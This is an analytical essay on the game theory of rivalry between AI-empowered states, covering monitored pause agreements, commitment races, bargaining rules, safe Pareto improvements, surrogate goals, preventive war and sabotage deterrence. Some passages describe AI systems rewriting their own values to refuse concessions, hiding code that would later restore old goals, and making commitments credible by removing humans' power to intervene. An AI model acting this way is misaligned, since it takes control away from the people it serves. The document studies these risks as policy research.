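In Gan's model, the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the time to respond falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. If the countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. Gan offers the model as a test for proposals such as Plan A of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which the United States and China would pause for five years.

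These dates come from illustrative inputs, and Gan does not present them as forecasts. They also depend on a temporary lead being valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level in the model first. More dangerous technology can weaken the agreement as well as strengthen it. In Gan's scenario where a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart, so its threat to respond to cheating is not credible. Cooperation is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

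Two rival superintelligences might be more evenly matched than the countries in the main example, which would make agreement harder. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. In that case, no agreement can start at the original monitoring cost, but one can at half that cost. If the two are equally capable, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, and an agreement is possible only if a lead must be at least 6.9 months to be decisive. Superintelligent verifiers might make monitoring much cheaper, but Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not the military secrets that inspections could expose.

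## Theory: commitment races and proposed remedies

A system that can bind itself to a treaty can also bind itself to a demand. In the seabed example, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.2 to B. If A's system makes itself unable to accept less than 0.79, B must choose between 0.21 and a war worth 0.2, so it gives in. If B's system binds itself first and will concede no more than 0.51, A gives in. Going first is worth almost 0.3 to either side, nearly everything they are bargaining over. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the ability to make commitments can cause conflict as well as prevent it.

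### Why each side wants to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that the advantage of committing first could push very capable AI systems into disaster. An agent that chooses only by expected consequences, ignoring how a situation came about, makes a threat whenever it expects the victim to give in without retaliating. It also gives in to credible threats, unless it expects this to invite many more, because resisting would only bring harm. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards. Because each adapts to whatever it cannot change, each wants to commit before the other does. A system that only wants to protect itself has the same incentive, since a vow never to give in works best on rivals who learn of it before they commit to a threat.

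To choose a good commitment, a system should find out what its rival wants and which demands the rival could accept. But in doing so it may learn that the rival has already bound itself, and then it is too late. It therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows too little to do so well. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot or let it grow. Both gain if they wait, but each gains most by taking the money just before the other does. If both systems commit in ignorance of each other, they may make incompatible demands that neither can withdraw.

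"First" in this argument refers to the order in which the sides learn about each other, not to the clock. Suppose B binds itself on Monday, and A binds itself on Friday without having heard about it. B gained nothing by committing earlier, because its commitment could not influence A's. Suppose instead that on Sunday, the day before B binds itself, A works out from what it knows of B's design that B is about to do so. If A cares only about consequences, it will give way before B has even committed, so understanding its rival better has made A's position worse. A system might therefore do better to avoid thinking about its rival until it has committed itself, even though it most needs to think about its rival before committing.

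People also make threats, but ruinous fights among them are fairly rare. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI systems might do worse. A system can make a lifelong commitment by changing its code, and can more easily convince others that the commitment is real. Some systems may be hard to retaliate against, and reputation may restrain them less than it restrains people. Brutal threats and costly fights also do happen among humans, especially where there is no government, and states already have no government above them. The point about reputation seems weaker for two states that expect to bargain with each other for decades, unless a single dispute is large enough to settle all the later ones.

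A leader who vows never to back down can usually still back down and accept the embarrassment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that an AI system's commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which is a reason to delegate more to AI. To win a commitment race, a state would have to give up its leaders' power to call off the threat. Kokotajlo argues that the stakes justify much more work on preventing disaster, without claiming that disaster is the likely result.

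### Two ideas of a fair deal

Kokotajlo describes two well-meaning systems that bind themselves only to resist unfair demands and still end up in all-out war, because they disagree about what counts as unfair. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other to any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard rules for dividing the gains from a deal.

Suppose A values every part of the seabed equally, while B can use only half of it. If A's share is a, then A's payoff is also a, and B's best payoff is the smaller of 1 and 2(1 − a). Both get 0 if talks fail.

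The Nash solution is the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Here, that deal splits the seabed in half, which gives A 0.5 and B 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get from any deal. That maximum is 1 for both, so their payoffs must be equal, and setting a = 2(1 − a) gives each 2/3.

| Rule | A's payoff | B's payoff | Product |
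|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.44 |

Each rule has a reasonable defence. A can complain that the Nash solution gives B the most it could get and A only half of the most it could get. B can complain that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution takes 1/3 from B so that A can gain 1/6. If A has bound itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they cannot agree. A will accept no less than 2/3, which leaves B at most 2/3, but B insists on 1, which leaves A at most 1/2. Both therefore get 0, and each believes it was only refusing to be exploited.

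More intelligence would not obviously lead the two sides to the same rule. Each rule follows from its own plausible axioms, and no proof shows which axioms are right. A system that serves one state also has a reason to favour whichever rule gives that state more. If each side had chosen the rule that favoured the other, A would have asked for 0.5 and B for 2/3, and some seabed would have been left over.

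### The odds of a clash

A simpler game shows how often such clashes might happen between sides that know the risk. Each side either insists on 0.6 of the prize or yields. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| A insists | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1 |

If A knows that B has bound itself to insist, A yields and gets 0.4 instead of 0.1. If instead each must choose without seeing the other's choice, and B insists with probability q, then A gets 0.6 − 0.5q on average by insisting and 0.5 − 0.1q by yielding. These are equal when q is 1/4. In the equilibrium where both sides randomise, each insists a quarter of the time, both insist in 1 case in 16, and each averages 0.475.

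Those odds depend on each side correctly judging how often the other will insist. If each thinks the other insists only a fifth of the time, insisting looks better to both, so both insist and a clash is certain.

The April 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group, describes how the same thing could happen between AI systems. Two systems can each create a successor locked into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's. Conditional commitments may not solve this. If one system promised to drop its demand should the other turn out to have made an incompatible one, the other could learn of the promise, insist on its own demand and wait for the first to back down. Each system might therefore prefer an unconditional demand.

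### Whether superintelligences would solve the problem easily

Kokotajlo argues that a superintelligence's ability to foresee the dangers of a commitment race may come too late, because the systems may have to choose their commitments before they are wise enough to choose well.

A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, denies that there is any such time pressure. It is mostly about superintelligences in distant parts of the universe that can learn about each other only by simulation. The post argues that a system only has to commit before it looks at what the other has committed to. Nobody gains by threatening a system that has not looked yet, so it can wait as long as it likes, think carefully, and bind itself to a reasonable demand before looking.

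Since the two demands might still overlap slightly, the post adds a graded punishment. Suppose two sides are dividing a pie and each has committed to taking 51 per cent. Each side destroys any part of the other's share above 49 per cent, plus half a point more for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each penalty therefore increases the other, but the process settles with 47 per cent left for each side. In general, the two sides together lose three times the amount by which their demands overlap. Two demands of 60 per cent would leave each side with only 20 per cent, so the scheme protects against only small misjudgements.

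A few days later, the author found what might be a fatal flaw. A system that has bound itself to a reasonable demand could do better by adding an exception, under which it yields to any rival that bound itself before it could have known about the exception. The exception would avoid a pointless fight without encouraging stubbornness, because it would benefit only rivals that did not know about it. But if careful systems reason this way, a rival gains by committing early and in ignorance, which restarts the race. A commenter thought that refusing stubborn rivals could still work, because the refusal punishes the earlier decision to become stubborn. The author found this plausible but was less sure than before that commitment races end fairly. The author still thinks graded punishment could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

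The original argument also applies poorly to rival states. Each state would probably have its system study the other's, and both systems might have learned from much of the same text, so they could hardly put off learning about each other until they were ready.

### Rewriting values to bargain better

A system could also bind itself by changing its goals so that it no longer wants to back down. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) considers such changes to an agent's utility function, the rule by which it ranks outcomes. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An AI system normally has a good reason to keep its goals, because a system that wants paperclips will produce more of them if it goes on wanting them. Miller and colleagues argue that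 this changes when other powerful agents can see, at least partly, what the system wants and treat it accordingly. The system should then adopt new values if it expects that doing so will better serve its old ones.

In one bargaining example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would find anything under $80 unbearable will probably get $80, as long as the other agent can see this. If both agents are like this, no split satisfies both, so they get nothing.

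The same method can make promises credible, because a system that rewrites itself to hate breaking its word no longer needs anyone to enforce its promises. But complete honesty can also put a system at a disadvantage. Suppose a castle is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids only the surrounding fields if it cannot tell which it faces. If the defender cannot lie, its silence reveals that the castle is weak, since it would have announced a strong one, and so it loses the castle half the time. A defender known to be capable of lying only ever has its fields raided, which may be better on average.

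A system could also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, but it would need a definition of blackmail. An agent that will not settle for less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, but it is hard to say exactly how it differs from one that asks for $50, or from a barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays. The two fairness rules have the same problem.

Rivals would have reason to doubt that a system's change of values was permanent. The system might hide a virus that would later restore its old goals, and even the changed system might not know about it. Miller and colleagues expect systems to devote resources to making their new values easy to verify and to searching themselves for such viruses. They think that a system with a few powerful rivals, as in a contest between two superintelligent states, would probably change its values somewhat. They think it would give up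 nearly all its original goals only if it had many competitors and the slightest disadvantage was fatal.

This would be a strange way to serve a state, because a loyal system would make itself prefer war to a deal that its state would gladly accept, in order to win a larger share. If its rival had done the same, the system would fight a war that its state's leaders and population wanted to avoid, and it would no longer share their reasons for stopping.

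### Making the clash less harmful

Some remedies accept that the two sides may make incompatible demands and try to reduce the damage when they do. One is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. In economics, a Pareto improvement benefits someone and harms nobody. This kind is called safe because nobody has to predict how the bargaining would otherwise have gone. That matters in a commitment race because each side may expect to win and would then reject any compromise based on the expected result.

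*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduces the idea with an example in which two countries want the same desert, where geologists have found oil. Each can claim the desert or leave it to the other, with or without an army. If both make armed claims, they will fight a devastating war. An unarmed country is at the mercy of an armed one, so both will arm. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts more than its own, but even excellent strategists may make incompatible claims.

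The parliaments can do better by telling their commissions to consider only the unarmed options and to treat two conflicting unarmed claims as if they were as bad as war. Each parliament's instructions apply only if the other gives the same ones. The commissions now face a game with the same structure as before, so they should make the same choices. If one would have given way, it still does, but if they would have gone to war, they now make conflicting claims with no armies behind them, which harms neither country. Neither parliament has to guess which country would have won.

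The argument assumes that removing options that are always worse than some alternative doesn't affect how the commissions play, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Both assumptions seem reasonable for faithful delegates, but the commissions must also take the artificial payoffs seriously. A commission that privately knew a clash was harmless would have little reason to give way.

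In a variant from *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), the delegates play a symbolic "token game" instead of making real moves. For instance, they write moves on slips of paper, and the players have promised in advance what they will do for each pair of slips. The players only need to be able to check afterwards that everyone kept the promise. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players. Its example is a game of Chicken in which a crash is worth −9 to each driver. One player also has an option to concede, which it would never choose by itself but which produces more total value than any ordinary outcome. By using payments to share this extra value, the players can move every payoff halfway towards 5.

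| Outcome for a player | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Dares while the other swerves | 5 | 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 | 4 |
| Swerves while the other dares | 1 | 3 |
| Both dare | −9 | −2 |

Because all the payoffs change in proportion, the incentives stay the same, and nobody does worse in any outcome. Some danger remains, because the −2 is the average result of a lottery the players run, which still leads to a real crash 5 times in 12.

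Payments alone cannot improve this game if nobody can concede, because every outcome except the crash already has the highest possible total, 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld then add an outsider, who buys a contract from the players that pays 24 if both delegates dare. In that case the players pay the outsider instead of crashing. They lose as much as they would have in the crash, so daring is as risky as before, but nothing is destroyed. If each delegate dares one time in six, the players can sell the contract for its average payout of 24/36, or about 0.67, which they keep whatever happens. The buyer must be unable to influence the game. This would be hard to ensure in a crisis between superpowers, because any third state that held the contract would profit from a confrontation.

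Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested the methods on randomly generated two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine options per player. Token games with payments offered safe improvements far more often than earlier methods, and the gains were larger. But a game often has several safe improvements, and each side may prefer a different one. Payments tended to make this disagreement harder to resolve, because they give the players more ways to divide the gain.

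### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is something unimportant that a system starts to care about so that anyone who wants to threaten it will threaten that instead. This is meant to make threats less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the name. Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, compares the new goal to a honeypot.

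Suppose B might threaten to destroy one of A's cities unless A gives up part of the seabed. A builds an empty platform and designs its system to value the platform as much as the city. B can then get the same concession by threatening the platform. If that threat is also easier to carry out, B has a reason to switch to it. A gives in as often as before, but when it refuses and B carries out the threat, A loses the platform instead of the city.

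*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) identifies two advantages of this approach. Unlike a vow to ignore all threats, it doesn't harm the side that makes the threats, and nobody has to judge which side has the stronger bargaining position. But B must believe that A's system has the new goal. The two threats must also be about equally attractive, and Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, warns that the sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each threat is. If A's system cares too little about the platform, B will keep threatening the city. If it cares too much, A has given B a better threat than B had before. The approach works only against threats meant to extract something. It would not help if B attacked to disarm A before the balance of power shifted, because destroying the platform would leave A's weapons intact.

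### Programs that renegotiate

Two systems that can read each other's code can agree on what to do if their demands clash. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study programs that do this, each with a default strategy such as an aggressive demand. If the other program is also willing to renegotiate and the two defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome, each program proposes an outcome that is better for both. If the proposals match, the programs carry out that outcome. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

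In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to both. If the assistants don't agree, both principals get 0. Each assistant might insist on its own principal's favourite because it expects the other to give way. Programs that renegotiate could then fall back on the third slot. The fallback may also be a milder conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two systems still fight for control, but one no longer sets off a doomsday device.

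Two programs that are willing to renegotiate may still want different improvements, which brings back the original bargaining problem. This can happen even though willingness to renegotiate seems to carry no risk, since it has no effect unless the other program agrees to an improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program. A shared rule then picks an outcome from the overlap. Each program can safely add fallback outcomes that give its rival no more than the rival would have got by conceding everything, or by sticking to its default if that was better, because these do not reward the rival for being stubborn. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if both sides follow this reasoning, each gets at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, which is 1 instead of 0 in the meeting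 example. They also prove that the sides will not always do better than this minimum.

The guarantee requires both sides to read each other's programs exactly, know each other's payoffs and submit their programs at the same time. Each side must also be certain that the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for adding the fallback outcomes. When an extra offer makes no difference to its expected payoff, each side must include it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, which summarises the result, lists great-power conflict among the disasters that failed bargaining could cause. Yet great powers hide their capabilities and rarely move at the same time. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave both complications to later work, and note that a side which moves first might reveal a secret by choosing whether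 to renegotiate.

### When milder conflict encourages higher demands

All these remedies can backfire if the two sides respond to a less harmful clash by demanding more. In the game where each side insists on 0.6 or yields, suppose a remedy raises the payoff from a clash from 0.1 to 0.3. If each side still insists a quarter of the time, its average payoff rises from 0.475 to 0.4875. But insisting is now less risky, and if both sides adjust, each insists half the time. They then clash in 1 case in 4 instead of 1 in 16, and the average payoff falls to 0.45, below the original 0.475.

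| Payoff from a clash | How often each side insists | Chance of a clash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.475 |
| 0.3, demands fixed | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.4875 |
| 0.3, demands adjust | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.45 |
| 0.4, demands adjust | Always | Certain | 0.4 |

The last row represents DiGiovanni and colleagues' minimum in this game, since yielding to a rival that insists also gives 0.4. Insisting would then carry no penalty, so both sides would always insist, and each would get less on average than with no remedy. Their theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns what a side gains by adding fallback outcomes to a strategy it already has. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda acknowledges that the fallback may leave a rival with little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. It suggests making the offer conditional, but has not confirmed that this works.

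Oesterheld and Conitzer's instructions avoid the problem by telling the commissions to treat a harmless clash as if it were war. But whoever writes the instructions still knows that the clash is harmless and may demand more from the start. The agenda therefore predicts that each side will accept a safe improvement only if the improvement has not led the other side to raise its demands. In one version of this condition, a side must make the same demands whether or not its rival takes part. In a stricter version, its demands must not depend even on whether it expects the rival to take part.

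Under the stricter condition, the order of decisions would matter. If a system adopts a surrogate goal first and chooses its demands afterwards, it will try to avoid threats against that goal and keep its demands moderate. If its makers set the demands first, knowing that threats will later target something they don't care about, they have less reason for restraint. States might then need to settle these matters while they are still designing their systems, well before any crisis.

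The agenda also leaves open whether its guarantees hold when one side moves first. A system that refuses to take part might bargain harder against one that does, which would put the participant at a disadvantage. Oesterheld has also pointed out that a strategy that improves on the default may not be the best alternative to it, so a rational side might choose a different one.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced systems would probably use safe improvements without special help. It is not confident enough to rely on this, partly because humans or early AI systems could rule out such improvements by mistake. For example, developers worried about misalignment might forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give that approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal in any later conflict. The Center's agenda suggests allowing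 an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans.

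## Theory: preventive war, preemption and deterrence

The remedies for clashing demands work best when both sides prefer a deal to war and disagree only about the terms. A state that expects to be much weaker next year may prefer to fight now because its rival cannot make any offer that will still hold once the rival is stronger. This can happen even if neither side has secrets or has made a reckless demand.

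### Why a declining side may fight now

Powell's argument concerns a shift in power that both sides foresee. Suppose A's system would win a war over the seabed today with probability 0.6. B is about to finish a better system, and next year A's chance will be only 0.1. If they fight, each side loses a tenth of whatever is still at stake, and the winner keeps the seabed for good. War now is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A.

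To keep the peace today, B can give A everything the seabed yields this year. But next year B could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of the remaining value by fighting, so it will leave A at most 0.2. The most A can get from peace therefore depends on how much of the total value comes this year.

| This year's part of the total value | Most A can get this year | Most A can get later | Peace in total | War now |
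|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| One half | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A attacks if this year counts for a fifth, even though B has offered all it credibly can, but waits if this year counts for half. Attacking and waiting are equally good for A when this year counts for three eighths.

The war is wasteful, as in the earlier examples. It is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. If B could bind itself to leave A 0.55 of the seabed for good, B would keep 0.45 and both would do better than by fighting. B would gladly make that promise today, but A knows that B could get 0.8 next year by breaking it.

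The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose each year counts for a fifth of the value that remains, and A's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in three equal yearly steps instead of one. B then has more years in which to compensate A while A is still fairly strong. Peace can give A up to 0.59, which is more than it expects from attacking, so A waits. When the present counts for almost nothing, A attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, which are 0.2 here. A smaller fall is therefore enough to make A attack when war would destroy less.

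Rival AI systems might make such shifts both large and fast. They also make it harder for the rising side to commit to future restraint, because a different system may have replaced the one that made the commitment. B's present system could sincerely promise restraint while B trains a successor that has no intention of honoring the promise. An enforcer that both sides trust could make that promise credible, but it would have to bind the successor before the successor existed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race. They think it particularly plausible if a rival cannot or will not commit in advance not to use AGI for domination.

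The leading state can also have a reason to attack. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves, as well as to deny them to rivals. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the first country to get AGI might launch a war of conquest before its rivals catch up. Powell's problem and the example above apply here too, because a leader that expects to lose its lead is also a declining power.

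### How large the shift could be

In the example where this year counts for a fifth, A attacks if its chance of winning next year will be below 0.275 and waits if it will be higher. A's choice therefore depends a good deal on how much military advantage a better AI system gives. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, claims that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. A country can fall behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles and still preserve the balance of power, but Aschenbrenner thinks it could not do so if it fell behind in superintelligence.

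The 2026 study from CNAS is more cautious. It proposes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the rest

The shift need not favour the first country to build the system, because losing control of it could leave that country worse off. According to the study, even a system that works as intended could sometimes be impossible to turn into power. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* makes a similar point about "wonder-weapons", such as a cyberattack that disarms the enemy completely. They would change war dramatically, but a powerful state would still face limits on turning military strength into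 the political results it wants.

If CNAS is right, A's chance might fall from 0.6 to 0.45 instead of 0.1. Peace could then give A 0.64, so A would have no reason to attack. On Powell's argument, the second of CNAS's four phases, when one state is on the cusp of AGI, looks especially dangerous because the state left behind expects its position to collapse. The last phase, when both states have AGI, is safer only if the two systems stay roughly level, and each new generation could open another gap.

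CNAS adds that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually and outsiders can't observe it. A gradual arrival would make peace easier to keep because power would shift over a longer period. But if outsiders couldn't observe it, each side would have to guess how far it had fallen behind, and a worried government might misjudge the gap.

A cautious estimate of the shift also does not rule out plans to prevent it. Stokes's study considers what a lagging state could do, and *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes some of the options. The lagging state could try to sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation. It could also bomb data centres with conventional munitions. The study recommends that American policymakers use a scenario exercise to work out when and how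 they might act against a Chinese AGI project.

### Preventive war and preemption

An attacker starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. It attacks preemptively because it believes the other side is about to strike, or because striking first brings an advantage. Preemption can happen even when neither side's long-run strength is changing.

Suppose A and B are equally strong and are dividing a seabed, and whichever strikes first would win all of it with probability 0.7. Fighting loses each of them the equivalent of 0.1 of the seabed. Striking first is worth 0.6 to either side, so each needs at least 0.6 of the seabed to accept peace, and there isn't enough for both. If the side that strikes first wins with probability 0.6 instead, each needs 0.5, and an even split is just enough to keep the peace. The first case is one of the commitment problems that Fearon identified.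 Both sides would gain if they kept a promise not to attack, but each would do better by breaking it while the other kept it.

Between superintelligences, the shift in power would probably come from a race to finish a stronger successor. A preventive attack by the side that was behind would target whatever the rival's successor needed, most obviously the data centres used to train it. The attacker could spend months planning, as long as it struck before the training finished. The rival would have reason to speed up the training or hide it, and either response would increase the pressure to attack soon.

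A first strike in cyberspace could be preemptive. A flaw in the other side's military networks is useful only until that side finds and repairs it. If an attack through that flaw would also disable the systems needed for retaliation, each side has to worry about striking second. One side might strike only because it thinks the other expects it to. Two systems that can act within seconds would have little time to discover such a mistake, and their governments would have even less time to discover it.

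In practice, the preventive and preemptive motives would mix. If B expects a preventive attack on its data centres, it has a reason to strike A's forces first. The motives still need different remedies. A declining side needs a guarantee about how the rivals will divide things later, but a side tempted to preempt needs to know that its own forces would survive if it waited, which a treaty on next year's division of the seabed would not ensure.

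### The "suicide region"

An AI race can also push states to act when acting is dangerous even for the winner. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two equally capable states that compete to deploy AGI and care only about average results. The same logic could apply to two states that already have superintelligences and are racing to deploy a stronger one.

Let V be the value of a system that works as intended, I the cost of deploying it, and π the chance that it is safe. This chance rises with the time spent on safety research. If the system is not safe, the resulting catastrophe costs each state D, whichever of them deployed it. If it is safe, the state that deployed second, or not at all, gets a share S of the value. The average payoffs are then:

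- deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy first: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π). Deployment is worthwhile in itself only when the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires V to exceed (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range of V between these two thresholds the suicide region. There, each state would rather deploy than let the other do so, although deploying makes both worse off on average.

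For example, suppose the prize is worth 10 and deploying the system lowers a state's payoff by 1. The system has an even chance of being safe, and the loser gets nothing. Each state then prefers leading to following, as it would for any prize worth more than 2.

| Loss from a catastrophe to each state | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following | Advantage of leading | Prize that would make deployment worthwhile |
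|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −6 | −10 | 4 | 22 |
| 200 | −96 | −100 | 4 | 202 |

A catastrophe ten times as bad widens the suicide region, because the prize would have to be much larger for deployment to make sense, but it does not reduce the advantage of leading.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where both states survive if neither strikes first, so the payoff from waiting is about zero. If π is now the chance of destroying the enemy's whole arsenal, a first strike is worthwhile only when the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / π. This threshold rises if war is more destructive or the arsenal is harder to destroy. In the AGI race, waiting offers no protection, because the state that waited suffers the same catastrophe if the rival's system fails and is completely dominated if it works. Tan therefore concludes that the race has no equivalent of the second strike, the retaliation that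 makes a nuclear attack suicidal.

This conclusion depends heavily on Tan's assumptions about the rival. Tan compares only leading and following, leaving out the case where neither state deploys and both get zero. Tan defends the omission by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. But suppose a state thinks that, if it holds back, its rival will deploy with probability q. In the first row of the table, the state loses 10q on average by holding back and 6 by deploying, so it should hold back if q is below 0.6. In the second row, it should hold back if q is below 0.96. The larger catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier after all, unless each state is practically certain that the other will deploy. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the stage before the race begins, in which mutual restraint is stable once the loss from misalignment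 exceeds the benefit of being first.

A state's belief that its own system is safer than its rival's can make the race worse. If it thinks its own system has a 0.5 chance of being safe and its rival's only 0.4, the advantage of leading grows by a tenth of D, which is 2 in the first row and 20 in the second. If each state believes it is the more careful one, the states most afraid of a catastrophe could be in the greatest hurry.

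Tan's main remedies are a penalty for unsafe deployment and a share of the prize for the loser. To make a state behave as if it cared about both countries' losses, the penalty would have to be twice the loss from the catastrophe, which nobody could pay if the catastrophe were global ruin. Smaller penalties would still help. Sharing looks more practical, since a loser's share of about 48 per cent would be enough in the first row. But the winner would have to hand over that share after it had become dominant, so sharing depends on the kind of promise that Powell's rising state cannot make.

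Monitoring has mixed effects. Reliable evidence that the rival is years from finishing lets a state take its time. The same monitoring could later reveal that the rival is about to finish, and the lagging state might then rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Tan's loser cannot punish the winner afterwards, but it may be able to act earlier. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after a first strike. Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt a training run, attack the data centre's computers or, as a last resort, bomb the building.

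Rivals would have two reasons to sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance. If the state loses control of its system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can threaten the survival of the others. Hendrycks and colleagues think that sabotage is easy enough, and the motives strong enough, that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the situation of the major AI powers. Under MAIM, no state would try to seize a monopoly on power, because it would expect to fail.

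MAIM thus turns the danger of preventive attack into a reason for restraint. In Powell's example, A can get at most 0.36 if it lets B finish the new system, but at least 0.5 if it can keep the balance where it is. Sabotage that is sure to work is therefore worthwhile if A expects to lose less than 0.14 by carrying it out, including through retaliation. If sabotage has only an even chance of working, A can be sure it is worthwhile only if that expected loss is below 0.07. When B believes that A will act, B has no reason to start the project, so A never has to carry out the threat.

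For this to work, A must be able to see the project in time, recognise it as a bid for dominance and stop it without starting a ruinous war. B must know roughly what would provoke A, and trust that A will otherwise leave it alone. To help, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states build AI infrastructure far from cities, make data centres more transparent to outsiders and tell each other in advance how they would escalate. They class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as an ordinary technical task, but defining thresholds, signalling intentions and watching a rival's projects as "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and have no clean solution.

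Critics doubt that the threat is credible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious time to attack, because AI progress has no equivalent of a first nuclear test.

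A defender of MAIM can answer some of these objections. A cyberattack could corrupt a crucial training run, and if that delayed the project enough, the saboteur would not need to destroy every data centre. Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 showed that a state at war will target such buildings, though disabling a superpower's AI industry would be much harder than hitting a few sites in smaller countries. On intelligence-gathering, IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China would watch American AI projects closely and that American security is probably too weak to prevent it. But the paper adds that more influential figures in China than in the United States appear sceptical about where today's language models will lead, and a government that doesn't expect superintelligence has less reason to attack a project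 that might produce it.

The lack of a threshold is the hardest objection to answer. Advance warnings and open data centres would help, but a state could improve its systems in many small steps, none of which would justify a war. It would also have an incentive to stay just below any threshold its rival set. A covert attack may also fail to deter, because the victim may take it for an accident and learn nothing about what its rival will tolerate.

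Other analysts propose making AI projects harder to attack. Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), discusses three ways to avert preventive attacks. A state can protect and hide its facilities so that an attack would fail, it can threaten to retaliate, or it can offer reassurance and rewards such as shared technology. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the idea of protection into a strategy called "AGI Rideout". The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals produced, without trying to win an all-out race or disrupting its own progress.

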